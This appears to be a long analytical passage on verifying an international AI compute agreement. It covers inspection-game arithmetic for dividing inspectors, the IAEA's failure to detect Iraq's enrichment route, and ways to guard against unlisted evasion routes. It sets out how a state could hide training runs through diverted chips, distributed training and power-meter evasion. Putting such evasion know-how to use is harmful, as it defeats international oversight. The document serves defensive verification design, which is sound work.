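With $G = 6$ and $L = 10$, deterring State A from using a route that always works requires a detection probability of 37.5 per cent. If the route works only half the time, 23 per cent is enough.

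### Two routes and nine teams

The numbers in this example are invented. State A can misuse its declared chips, which is worth 10 if nobody notices, or train more slowly at a hidden site, which is worth 6. Both routes always work, getting caught carries a penalty of 10, and complying is worth zero. The inspectorate has nine teams. Each team at the declared data centres adds 10 percentage points to the chance of catching misuse, while each team searching for hidden chips adds 5 points to the chance of finding them.

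| Teams at declared sites / searching | Chance of catching misuse / hidden site | State A's payoff from misuse / hidden site | State A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 / 0 | 90% / 0% | −8.0 / +6.0 | Hidden site |
| 6 / 3 | 60% / 15% | −2.0 / +3.6 | Hidden site |
| 4 / 5 | 40% / 25% | +2.0 / +2.0 | Either |
| 2 / 7 | 20% / 35% | +6.0 / +0.4 | Misuse |
| 0 / 9 | 0% / 45% | +10.0 / −1.2 | Misuse |

Six teams at the declared sites are enough to deter misuse, so moving the other three there would only make the hidden site more attractive. The best division is four and five, which leaves State A with nothing to gain by switching routes. It still gains 2 by cheating, and deterring it from both routes would take at least 12.5 teams.

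In an inspection game, neither side knows the other's choice in advance. *Inspection and crime prevention* says such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which at least one side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If State A always misused its declared chips, the inspectors would move their teams there, and State A would then do better using a hidden site. At the equilibrium in this example, the inspectors again divide their teams four and five. If the inspectors consider both violations equally harmful, State A uses the hidden site two-thirds of the time, because a team searching for it is half as effective as one checking the declared chips.

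Suppose State A also has a third route that is worth 3 to it and that inspectors can't detect. Assigning about 3.5 teams to the declared sites and 3.75 to searching would reduce the value of the other two routes to 3 as well. The remaining 1.75 teams could catch more violations on those two routes, but they couldn't make State A less willing to cheat.

Nuclear inspectors made this mistake in Iraq. Mayhew explains in *A Lexical History of the State-Level Concept and Issues for Today* (2021) that they concentrated on declared facilities, although their legal authority was wider. In its statement for 1990, the IAEA reported no sign that any state had diverted a significant amount of safeguarded material. At the time, Iraq was secretly working on several enrichment methods, and by one estimate it could have had a weapon by autumn 1993.

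Proposals for AI agreements also concentrate on declared facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into 15 kinds for monitored facilities, 11 for new chips and only 8 for finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. But they don't conclude that most research should go to that search, because progress may be easier on the other two problems.

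The example also assumes that every extra team improves detection by the same amount. *Multi-agent interaction and nonlinear Markov games* (2019) describes a model by Avenhaus and Kilgour in which one inspector divides effort between two countries, and the best division depends on how detection rises with effort. If the first few teams improve detection the most, the inspector should spread the teams out. If a small search is unlikely to find anything, it may be better to choose one place at random and search it thoroughly.

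### Routes that make one another worse

The game treats the routes as separate, but a failure on one can make another more dangerous. Barnett records these links for his fifteen pathways. The rows most relevant to State A are:

| Pathway | May directly cause | Makes worse | Can governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untracked existing chips | A dangerous model | Distributed training, algorithmic progress, failed research restrictions, refusal of inspections, weak deterrence | With difficulty |
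| Distributed training | A dangerous model | Algorithmic progress, release of a dangerous model, refusal of inspections | With difficulty |
| Algorithmic progress | A dangerous model | Distributed training | Almost impossible |
| Failed research restrictions | Distributed training, algorithmic progress, new paradigms | – | With difficulty |
| A dangerous model | Its release, release of an autonomous model | Failed research restrictions | Almost impossible |
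| States refuse inspections | A dangerous model, failed research restrictions | All failures to track or monitor chips | Yes |

Untracked chips make algorithmic progress more dangerous because their effects multiply. A tenfold better algorithm would cut the time State A needs with 2,000 unaccounted chips from four years to less than five months. If inspectors had kept the unaccounted stock to 200 chips, State A would still need four years with the better algorithm. Distributed training adds to the danger by letting State A combine small stocks of chips that would be of little use separately.

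Eight of Barnett's pathways may lead directly to a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to monitor inference as well as training, even on small clusters. State A's agreement is especially vulnerable because it allows declared training runs of any size, so another member could legally train a dangerous model and State A could then steal it.

Inspectors could also rank routes by reversibility, using Barnett's ratings. They can return diverted chips to a declared data centre, but they can't be sure of recovering every copy of a model. They should therefore tolerate less risk on the routes that end in copying. The ratings and links are Barnett's own judgements, though, and he doesn't estimate how strong any link is.

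### Steps that several routes share

Diversion, old stock, secret imports and small sites all depend on chips that are missing from the inspectors' register, so one worldwide chip balance covers a third of State A's routes. It also limits how much State A can use a stolen model or a better algorithm outside its declared data centres. Scher and colleagues argue that this gives some protection even against secret government programmes, because they will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

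Other measures cover fewer routes, but still more than one. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras at declared data centres, which could reveal chip removal and tampering with the monitoring equipment. They also suggest comparing each building with its declared design, as nuclear inspectors do, in case it contains a hidden room of chips. Inspectors who can trace several accounts to their final owner can use the same skills and records to investigate rented chips, distillation and small orders for scattered sites.

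A shared measure can be worthwhile even if it is weaker on each route than a specialised one. In the nine-team example, suppose a team that follows up tips from insiders adds 5 percentage points to the chance of detection on both routes. Eight of these teams and one at the declared sites would bring the chance of detection to 50 per cent for misuse and 40 per cent for the hidden site. State A would then gain nothing by cheating, whereas achieving this with only specialised teams took 12.5 of them.

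If a measure shared by several routes fails, those routes open at once. For example, if a manufacturer left 10,000 chips out of its records, State A could use them in one building or in hundreds, and the chip balance would not detect either case.

### When detection probabilities don't multiply

Inspectors can multiply together each method's chance of a miss, as Listner and colleagues do, only if the methods fail independently. Satellite images, aerial photographs and electricity records don't fail independently, because all three work less well on smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that aerial photographs are sharper than satellite images but show the same cooling equipment.

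Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all hidden sites are large and half are small. Each of the three methods finds 90 per cent of the large ones and 10 per cent of the small ones, so each finds half of the total. Even if the methods are independent among sites of the same size, together they find 99.9 per cent of large sites and only 27 per cent of small ones, or about 64 per cent overall. Multiplying the methods' overall chances of a miss would wrongly put the combined detection rate at 87.5 per cent. State A would presumably build a small site, so inspectors should plan on a 27 per cent chance of detection.

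A method that works equally well on sites of any size would help much more. If checking sellers' invoices had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing the chips, the chance of finding the small site would rise from 27 to 64 per cent.

State A's government could also block more than one method at once. Aircraft need access to its airspace and electricity records require the cooperation of its utilities, although satellite imaging requires no permission.

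Using the same method repeatedly raises a similar problem. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the chips could detect synchronous training, in which the chips work in step, at a site that had declared only inference. After a day of readings, the meter missed about one in seven runs that used the strongest evasion found. Two weeks of readings might not reduce that share much, because an evasion that works on the first day may keep working.

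The same evasion needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model. A run that normally takes 4 per cent of State A's yearly chip-hours would then take nearly 8 per cent, which would be easier to find in the computing account. Power meters and computing accounts therefore work better together than one would expect from either alone, because evading one makes the other more effective.

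### State A's completed table

The table lists the objectives for all twelve routes. Times assume that chips run at 40 per cent of full speed, and the "ten months" figure assumes 10,000 H100-equivalents. The amounts and deadlines in the objectives are choices. The confidence ratings are judgements about whether inspectors could meet those objectives, and the last column gives the basis for each rating.

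| Route | Time | Shared step | Objective | Kind | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2 weeks to 5 months | Using declared chips | Account for 97.4% of chip-hours every month | Activity | Low | Mostly judgement, with one test of power meters |
| Diversion | 10 months | Getting untracked chips | Keep unaccounted chips below 6,400 | Stock | High | Judgement, from sampling arithmetic |
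| Old stock | 10 months | Getting untracked chips | Same limit | Stock | Low | Evidence from ownership estimates |
| Secret imports | 10 months | Getting untracked chips | Same limit | Stock | Medium for new chips | Evidence from smuggling cases |
| Rental | 10 months | Hiding the final owner | Identify users of 750 or more H100-equivalents within 30 days | Activity | Medium | Evidence that it happens, judgement on detection |
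| Small sites | 10 months or more | Getting untracked chips, hiding the final owner | Notice linked purchases of 2,000 H100-equivalents within 90 days | Signs | Low | Simulation and smaller real runs |
| Uncounted chips | Unknown | Hiding the final owner | None yet | – | Very low | Judgement |
| Better algorithm | 2 weeks on 20,000 chips, after a tenfold gain | Recruiting skilled people | Lower the threshold every six months | Revision | Low | Evidence on past progress, judgement on future progress |
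| Stolen weights | Hours | Getting chips to run the model | Report suspected theft within three days | Signs | Low | Judgement |
| Distillation | 2 weeks on 1,000 chips, after collecting the answers | Hiding the final owner | Identify a million-exchange campaign within a week | Signs | Medium | Evidence from developers' own reports |
| Open-weight model | Hours, or 2 months with much more training | Getting chips to run or train the model | Test models before release | – | Low | Judgement |
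| Longer inference | Immediate | Using declared chips | None, because the agreement allows it | – | – | – |

Diversion gets a high rating because a random sample of only 71 registered chips would give a 90 per cent chance of noticing that 6,400 were missing. This assumes that the register is correct and that State A can't move chips around ahead of the inspectors.

There is much more evidence on whether each route works than on how well inspectors could detect it. Rankings of inspection measures, where they exist, are informal. For restrictions on algorithmic research, Scher ranked 28 measures by weighing drawbacks, such as loss of privacy, against likely effectiveness, but did not calculate a score for either.

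To prevent an undeclared run of $10^{26}$ FLOP, inspectors should put the most effort into the chip balance, because so many routes depend on it. Their second priority should be checking the work done on declared chips, where State A could finish a run fastest. Revising the threshold requires negotiators and testers, so it takes little of inspectors' time.

Several of the routes to the second end point, an equally capable model, are legal. Allen and colleagues keep permitted activities in their graph and give them a detection probability of zero. In their example, a state that may make weapons material in military plants has no reason to misuse civil ones. Likewise, if State A can get what it wants from an open-weight model, it gains little from a hidden run, and inspections will do little to stop it from getting the capability. A hidden run is worth watching for only to the extent that it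 could produce something better than the open-weight model.

### Ranking states as well as routes

An inspectorate with many member states also has to divide its effort among them. Inspecting them all equally would be wasteful, because a country with only 500 H100s would need nearly 16 years to reach $10^{26}$ FLOP. But when the IAEA began planning for each state separately, some of its members suspected discrimination.

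According to Mayhew, the disagreement became heated in 2012. Hibbs (2014) recounts in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that Russia in particular asked whether information that one government supplied about another would bias safeguards. Hibbs thought the IAEA needed to answer, but pointed out that Russia had supplied such information itself, including about South Africa's weapons programme. The concern has some basis. Interviewed by Gevorgyan (2026) in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, Tariq Rauf says that the agency can't independently verify intelligence, so it needs other evidence before it can act.

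The agency replied in the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) that it would follow uniform procedures and had no aim of shifting inspections from one group of states to another. It also limited the state-specific factors that it would consider to six:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the agency's latest conclusion about the state
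- the state's nuclear facilities and technical capabilities
- the competence of its national authority for nuclear accounting
- which measures the agency is able to carry out there
- how well the state cooperates
- the agency's past experience in the state

This did not end the argument. In *IAEA Safeguards System*, Bytchkov and Cooley report doubts about whether anyone can objectively assess cooperation or the national authority's competence. They add that even the state concerned can't see its own inspection plan, and that nobody outside the agency has assessed how well the plans work. Russia still objects, and at the 2026 review conference of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty its representative called the state-level approaches "merely an experiment" until the agency submits a full report to its board for a decision (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*).

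Automation is one proposed remedy. *Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* (Niemeyer, Listner and colleagues, 2015) tests its software on an invented state and argues that the results are non-discriminatory. The software does treat states with the same grades the same way, but experts still assign the grades, and the software can't correct an unfair one.

An AI inspectorate should still rank states, but by things it can measure, such as the number of chips, the available power and the number of chips unaccounted for. It could publish the formula and show each state its own result. Foreign intelligence could prompt a question or a visit, but it shouldn't change a state's rank until inspectors have confirmed it. Every state should face some chance of inspection, including those that declare few chips, since a state's declaration would not include a hidden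 cluster.

Publishing the formula need not help a state cheat. In an inspection game, the inspectorate can announce how likely it is to visit each site, as long as it keeps secret which sites it has drawn. A state could then check that it was being treated the same as others with similar chips, without learning where inspectors would go next.

A ranking by chips would also put the United States and China at the top, so the heaviest burden would fall on the two countries whose consent matters most. This is the reverse of the nuclear system, which places the lightest burden on the states that already have weapons. The two countries may well call that discrimination too, but inspecting them less would leave the fastest routes open.

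## Guarding against routes missing from the list

Even if inspectors rank State A's routes and divide their teams well, State A can still evade them by using a route that nobody listed, as Iraq did with nuclear inspectors in the 1980s.

### The method that experts had dismissed

Iraq used electromagnetic separation, among other methods, to enrich uranium. A machine fires a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of uranium-235 more than that of the heavier uranium-238, so collectors in different places can catch the two separately. The United States built such machines for the wartime Manhattan Project and ran into serious problems when it scaled them up. By the 1980s hardly anyone expected a state to try the method again. Davis and Kay, who both served on inspection teams in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, write in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*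 that the intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts all overlooked it.

The experts knew about the process but misjudged what a state could do with it forty years later. Iraq started from unclassified Manhattan Project data and made the separators more reliable with microprocessors, fibre optics and computer-assisted manufacturing. The main plant, at Tarmiya, had room for 70 large separators and at full performance could have produced 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Only eight separators were running when the war began, and Davis and Kay don't know whether Iraq could have made all 70 work.

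Iraq could buy the parts openly because export controls didn't cover them. It ordered the huge iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form that wouldn't arouse suspicion, then finished them at home. It developed the machines at Tuwaitha, where IAEA inspectors already visited two reactors but checked only declared nuclear material. Thome (1992), a member of the IAEA team that planned the post-war inspections, recalls that the team knew about Iraq only what the agency's twice-yearly inspections had shown. The weapons programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and may have cost 5 to 10 billion dollars.

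The surprise wasn't complete. Outsiders knew that Iraq was extracting uranium from phosphates, as Grape, Branger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development of uranium and plutonium based nuclear weapons*. Poor security had also exposed its work on centrifuges, the spinning machines that later became the preferred way to enrich uranium. Outsiders could therefore tell that Iraq was trying to enrich uranium, but not how far it had got.

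### What the IAEA changed

Before 1991 the IAEA mostly checked that a state's declarations were correct. Over the next two years, its governing board asked it to check that they were also complete (IAEA, 2013). A reform programme followed, and in 1997 the board approved the additional protocol, with its wider rights of access. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) calls the protocol the centrepiece of a shift away from routine accounting for declared material. The agency's experiences in South Africa and North Korea also led to it, according to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*.

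The Physical Model, which analysts now use to draw up paths, came out of the same reforms. Feldman and Reed (2017) write in *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* that it has a separate volume for each major step of the nuclear fuel cycle. An analyst who had a good entry on electromagnetic separation and saw an order for giant iron cores would at least have known what to ask. But the model covers only processes that somebody has thought to describe.

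Wider powers also help only if inspectors use them. The IAEA has long had the right to demand a special inspection where it suspects something undeclared. Kelley (2023), a former inspector, says in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that the agency has in practice forfeited that right by hardly using it in some 50 years. He counts two minor exceptions, in Romania in 1992 and North Korea in 1993. The agency prefers informal visits that both sides can call voluntary. An AI inspectorate with a similar right should use it often, in small matters, so that each use doesn't become a crisis.

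### Why the AI list stays open

Even an unlisted nuclear route has to start with uranium or thorium, and a large enrichment plant is a big industrial site; the one at Tarmiya had its own 175-megawatt substation. An unlisted AI route might have no ingredient in common with the listed ones. Chips come closest to a common ingredient. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect chips to remain useful to inspectors however methods change, because specialised chips far outperform other hardware. But a new method could need so few chips that inspectors could not reliably account for them.

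AI methods also change faster. Iraq began working on electromagnetic separation in 1982 and was still installing machines when the war started. Someone listing AI routes in early 2023 would probably have left out models that improve by reasoning for longer, and dismissed training over the internet as impractical. In 2026 Rahman had to raise one assumption in his simulation of distributed training about ninefold because a real training run had exceeded it. People had already suggested using underwater data centres to get around an agreement, but nobody had seriously assessed the idea until Teague and colleagues did in September 2026.

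Research can create a new route after the parties have signed the agreement. A state that discovers a new enrichment process still has to build the plant, but State A already has 200,000 chips and could use a new training method as soon as its researchers had the code working. The agreement might encourage such research, because a limit on computing makes methods that need less of it more valuable.

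### Signs that don't depend on the route

The worldwide chip balance gives some protection against unlisted routes. If State A finds a new use for 10,000 undeclared chips, inspectors can notice that the chips are missing without knowing what State A is doing with them. Iraq's phosphate project was a similar clue, since every enrichment method needs uranium. The balance doesn't help if the new route uses declared chips, very few chips or hardware that nobody counts.

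Almost any large programme needs money and staff, but Iraq's electromagnetic programme reached industrial scale undetected. State A's hidden site would cost about $500 million, at most a tenth of what Iraq spent even before adjusting for inflation, and would need far fewer people. But its researchers would come from a small profession, and inspectors could already be following the movements of its members.

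Unexplained capability is the broadest sign. If State A starts using a model far better than its declared training runs could have produced, inspectors know they have missed something, whatever the route. But they see this only after State A has the model, and only if State A uses it where outsiders can tell. The gap is also hard to interpret unless it is very large, because better algorithms could be an innocent explanation for a smaller one.

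A state's reaction to attention can also be revealing. During the Gulf War, analysts thought the Iraqi site at Tarmiya might be a centrifuge or missile plant. An American plane diverted from another mission hit its largest building with a few rockets, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out. In June 1991, inspectors arrived without notice at an Iraqi military compound, and guards kept them out. From a water tower just inside the fence, the inspectors saw about 100 trucks leaving at the back. They caught up with the convoy and photographed it under fire. A sudden clear-out is suspicious on any route. A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence, because an honest state may have military secrets in the building.

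Each of these signs is weak evidence by itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one state in 100 runs a secret programme, and that each sign appears in 60 per cent of those states and 10 per cent of the others.

| Independent signs seen | Chance of a secret programme |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 69% |

One sign justifies a question, and three justify a visit, but the signs are often not independent. For example, a single lawful defence project could take researchers out of public view, raise spending and lead a government to refuse visitors.

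### Tips from insiders

An insider can reveal a route that no analyst has imagined. In May 1991, while the first inspection team was in Iraq, a defector fled the country and said he had worked as an electrical engineer on a huge electromagnetic project. His testimony made it much easier to work out what Tarmiya was for. In 2002 a dissident group revealed two secret sites in Iran, including an enrichment plant designed for up to 50,000 centrifuges.

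Both tips came late. Iraq had been working on the method for about nine years, and the Iranian plant was at an advanced stage of construction. Small projects are also much less likely to leak. A secret algorithm might need no more than 50 insiders, and at the earlier rate of 0.5 per cent per insider, a project with 50 has only a 22 per cent chance of a leak.

Outsiders may also notice a missing route, but this helps only if someone listens to them. In *Iraq's calutrons*, Gsponer (2001) says he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use electromagnetic separation, though he didn't write his report on it until 1995. Iraqi officials told inspectors that the secret enrichment programme began after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, which is hard to reconcile with his date. An inspectorate can't act on every such claim, but it could record each one and check it against later evidence.

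### Adversarial review

The parties could pay a separate team to look for routes that the analysts had missed. Two teams working independently would also give a rough idea of how many routes are still missing. If one team lists $n_1$ routes, the other lists $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Ecologists use the same formula to estimate animal populations. If the teams list 12 and 10 routes and 8 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15, of which the teams have found 14. If only 5 appear on both lists, the estimate rises to 24, of which they have found 17.

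The estimate is too low when both teams have the same blind spot. In 1990, two panels of enrichment experts would probably both have left out electromagnetic separation, and they would have taken false reassurance from the formula. Reviewers therefore need different backgrounds. Kelley says inspectors should have broad industrial experience, and so should these reviewers. Davis, for example, went to Iraq as an expert on particle accelerators and construction rather than as a safeguards inspector.

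The Iraqi case also suggests that reviewers should start with the routes experts have rejected, since experts had considered Iraq's route and dismissed it. Reviewers should ask whether the reasons for each rejection still hold. For secret chip manufacture, they would ask whether any plant would still be too large to hide. This check would help less with methods that nobody has invented yet.

A state could learn how to cheat from a published review. Daley suggests giving the most sensitive tests to a panel that both sides trust. The panel would publish its conclusions and their uncertainty but protect its methods. He also wants the parties to agree beforehand on what kind of adversary to assume, and he wants other researchers to repeat the tests.

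### Krawec's public database

Analysts also need to notice when a new method becomes practical. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a public database modelled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. The IAEA's system searches the web for keywords about nuclear technology and adds new items twice a day. It tags each item by country, facility and stage of the fuel cycle, and ranks it by likely relevance. An analyst responsible for the country then confirms or discards each item, which takes five minutes to an hour a day.

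The AI version would collect material such as research papers, patents, model announcements, company disclosures and shipping data on computing hardware. Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's verification tools with possible AI equivalents and considers this one of the most feasible, because independent researchers could build it without the consent of any government or developer. She considers full hardware inventories, which State A's chip balance would require, much less feasible for now because no authority can demand them.

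For a list of routes, the database would be most useful as an early warning. It could have recorded the first papers on low-communication training in 2023 and each larger run that followed. Krawec accepts that its coverage would be incomplete. Secret research wouldn't appear, and a keyword search can miss the same methods as the list, because it finds little about a method that nobody thought to search for. The database's operators could partly correct this by also looking for sudden growth in work on any training method, whatever its name.

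Krawec also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing what states report, what inspectors find and what other sources show. A contradiction among these can expose a violation before anyone has identified the route.

### Margins and reviews

A safety margin can protect against an unknown method if the method only reduces the computing needed for training. Harack and colleagues already design for bad conditions, assuming, for example, that training across many sites loses hardly any efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly. For State A, the parties could divide the limit of 6,400 unaccounted chips by three. Those chips would then still not be enough if an unlisted method cut the computing needed by two-thirds.

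The inspectors' count would then have to be much more accurate. With the standard error of 3,000 chips in the earlier example, the upper bound on missing chips at 90 per cent confidence would be about 3,800, even if the books showed none missing. The new limit would be about 2,100, so State A would fail even if it were honest. For an honest State A to pass, inspectors would have to cut the standard error to about 1,700 chips, or 0.8 per cent of its declared stock. A margin of this kind would not prevent the theft of a model.

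Regular reviews limit how long a route can be missing from the list. The parties already have to revise the threshold as algorithms improve, and they could review the routes at the same meetings. With yearly reviews, a method that appeared just after one meeting could stay off the list for 365 days, while State A's hidden site could finish its run in 289. With reviews every six months, even if inspectors found the site immediately after the next meeting, about 107 days would remain before the run finished, barely more than the 90 the parties need to respond.

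Some events should therefore reopen the list early. These could include a published training run that needs far less computing or communication than earlier ones, a credible tip about an unknown method, or a capability that no listed route explains. A secret discovery might not lead to any of these events until State A had used it.

States will resist every addition to the list if each one gives inspectors new powers. When the IAEA explained its state-level planning in 2014, it assured members that the change brought no additional rights or obligations. An AI agreement could fix inspectors' access rights at the start and let technical staff update the list without changing those rights. The rights would need to be broad, because the parties may not be able to widen them quickly. The IAEA took about six years to get from the discoveries in Iraq to the additional protocol.

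### When imagined routes become demands

A longer list also creates political problems. Supporters can use each new route to demand more access, and opponents can use it to argue that nobody could verify the agreement. Daley compares this with the talks on a nuclear test ban in early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections could help when seismologists couldn't distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for spying. The talks failed to produce a full ban, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

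In theory, a country could cheat on a nuclear test ban by setting off an explosion in a large underground cavity to muffle it. The effect was real, but how much it would help a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of construction and the other signs that the work would leave. Opponents of a ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat, while supporters could stress the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley expects the same argument over compute thresholds, and warns that some proposed technical requirements will be attempts to kill the agreement.

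The access needed to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses for a rival to exploit in war. Daley cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. The problem is worst where permitted and forbidden work could take place in the same building, as in State A's data centres. Unlisted routes add to it, because inspectors who don't know what they are looking for have a reason to look at everything.

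Daley fears that these problems will make each other worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which raises doubts about its compliance. Opponents in other countries use those doubts to demand stricter verification, which requires more access. Better analytical software can add to the problem, because software that detects a forbidden run may also infer a laboratory's research schedule from harmless data. Daley would let the inspected state check what information leaves its sites, and would require tested evidence for any new demand for access. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but this falls far short of protecting a whole agreement against a hostile government.

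Analysts could therefore add an imagined route to State A's list on fairly weak evidence, but inspectors should ask for new access only after a test has shown that the route could work at the scale that matters.

### How much doubt to accept

The parties will have to accept some chance that the list is incomplete. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, then US secretary of state, who said in 1988 testimony about a missile treaty, "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification." He still judged that treaty's verification good enough.

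The IAEA also works with a good deal of uncertainty. In 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol. For 75 of them, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For 61 others, it could conclude this only for declared material.

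For an AI agreement, suppose a share $q$ of attempts to cheat would use an unlisted route. If inspectors catch attempts on listed routes with probability $p$ and attempts on unlisted ones, through general signs, with probability $u$, the chance that they miss an attempt is

$$(1-q)(1-p) + q(1-u).$$

If 20 per cent of attempts use unlisted routes, and verifiers detect 90 per cent of attempts on listed routes and 30 per cent of those on unlisted routes, they would miss 22 per cent of all attempts. Perfect detection on the listed routes would reduce this only to 14 per cent.

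Deterrence is harder if State A knows that its route is unlisted, since it then faces only the 30 per cent chance of detection. That is just below the 32 per cent needed to deter cheating in Gan's example. The parties can strengthen deterrence by keeping the details of the list confidential. If State A thinks there is an even chance that its route is listed, its estimated chance of detection rises to 60 per cent.

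Inspectors can estimate $p$ and perhaps $u$, but they can only guess at $q$. They also can't decide whether missing 22 per cent of attempts is acceptable. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that technical evidence narrows the plausible answers but political actors choose among them. Their choice should depend on what the agreement is for. State A has promised only to declare its large runs, so a missed run would deprive the other parties of a warning, and they might accept a 22 per cent chance of that. Parties to a ban like MIRI's probably wouldn't accept it, because they think one successful attempt could be catastrophic.

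A government may also reject a level of doubt that an earlier one accepted. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) recounts how the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. The Trump administration argued, among other things, that its inspection and verification provisions were too weak, and the deal's supporters denied this. The IAEA could not settle the dispute, because it inspects and reports while states decide how to respond. The parties to an AI agreement could write down the detection probabilities they had accepted and the evidence behind them. That wouldn't stop a government from leaving, but the others could ask it which figures had changed.
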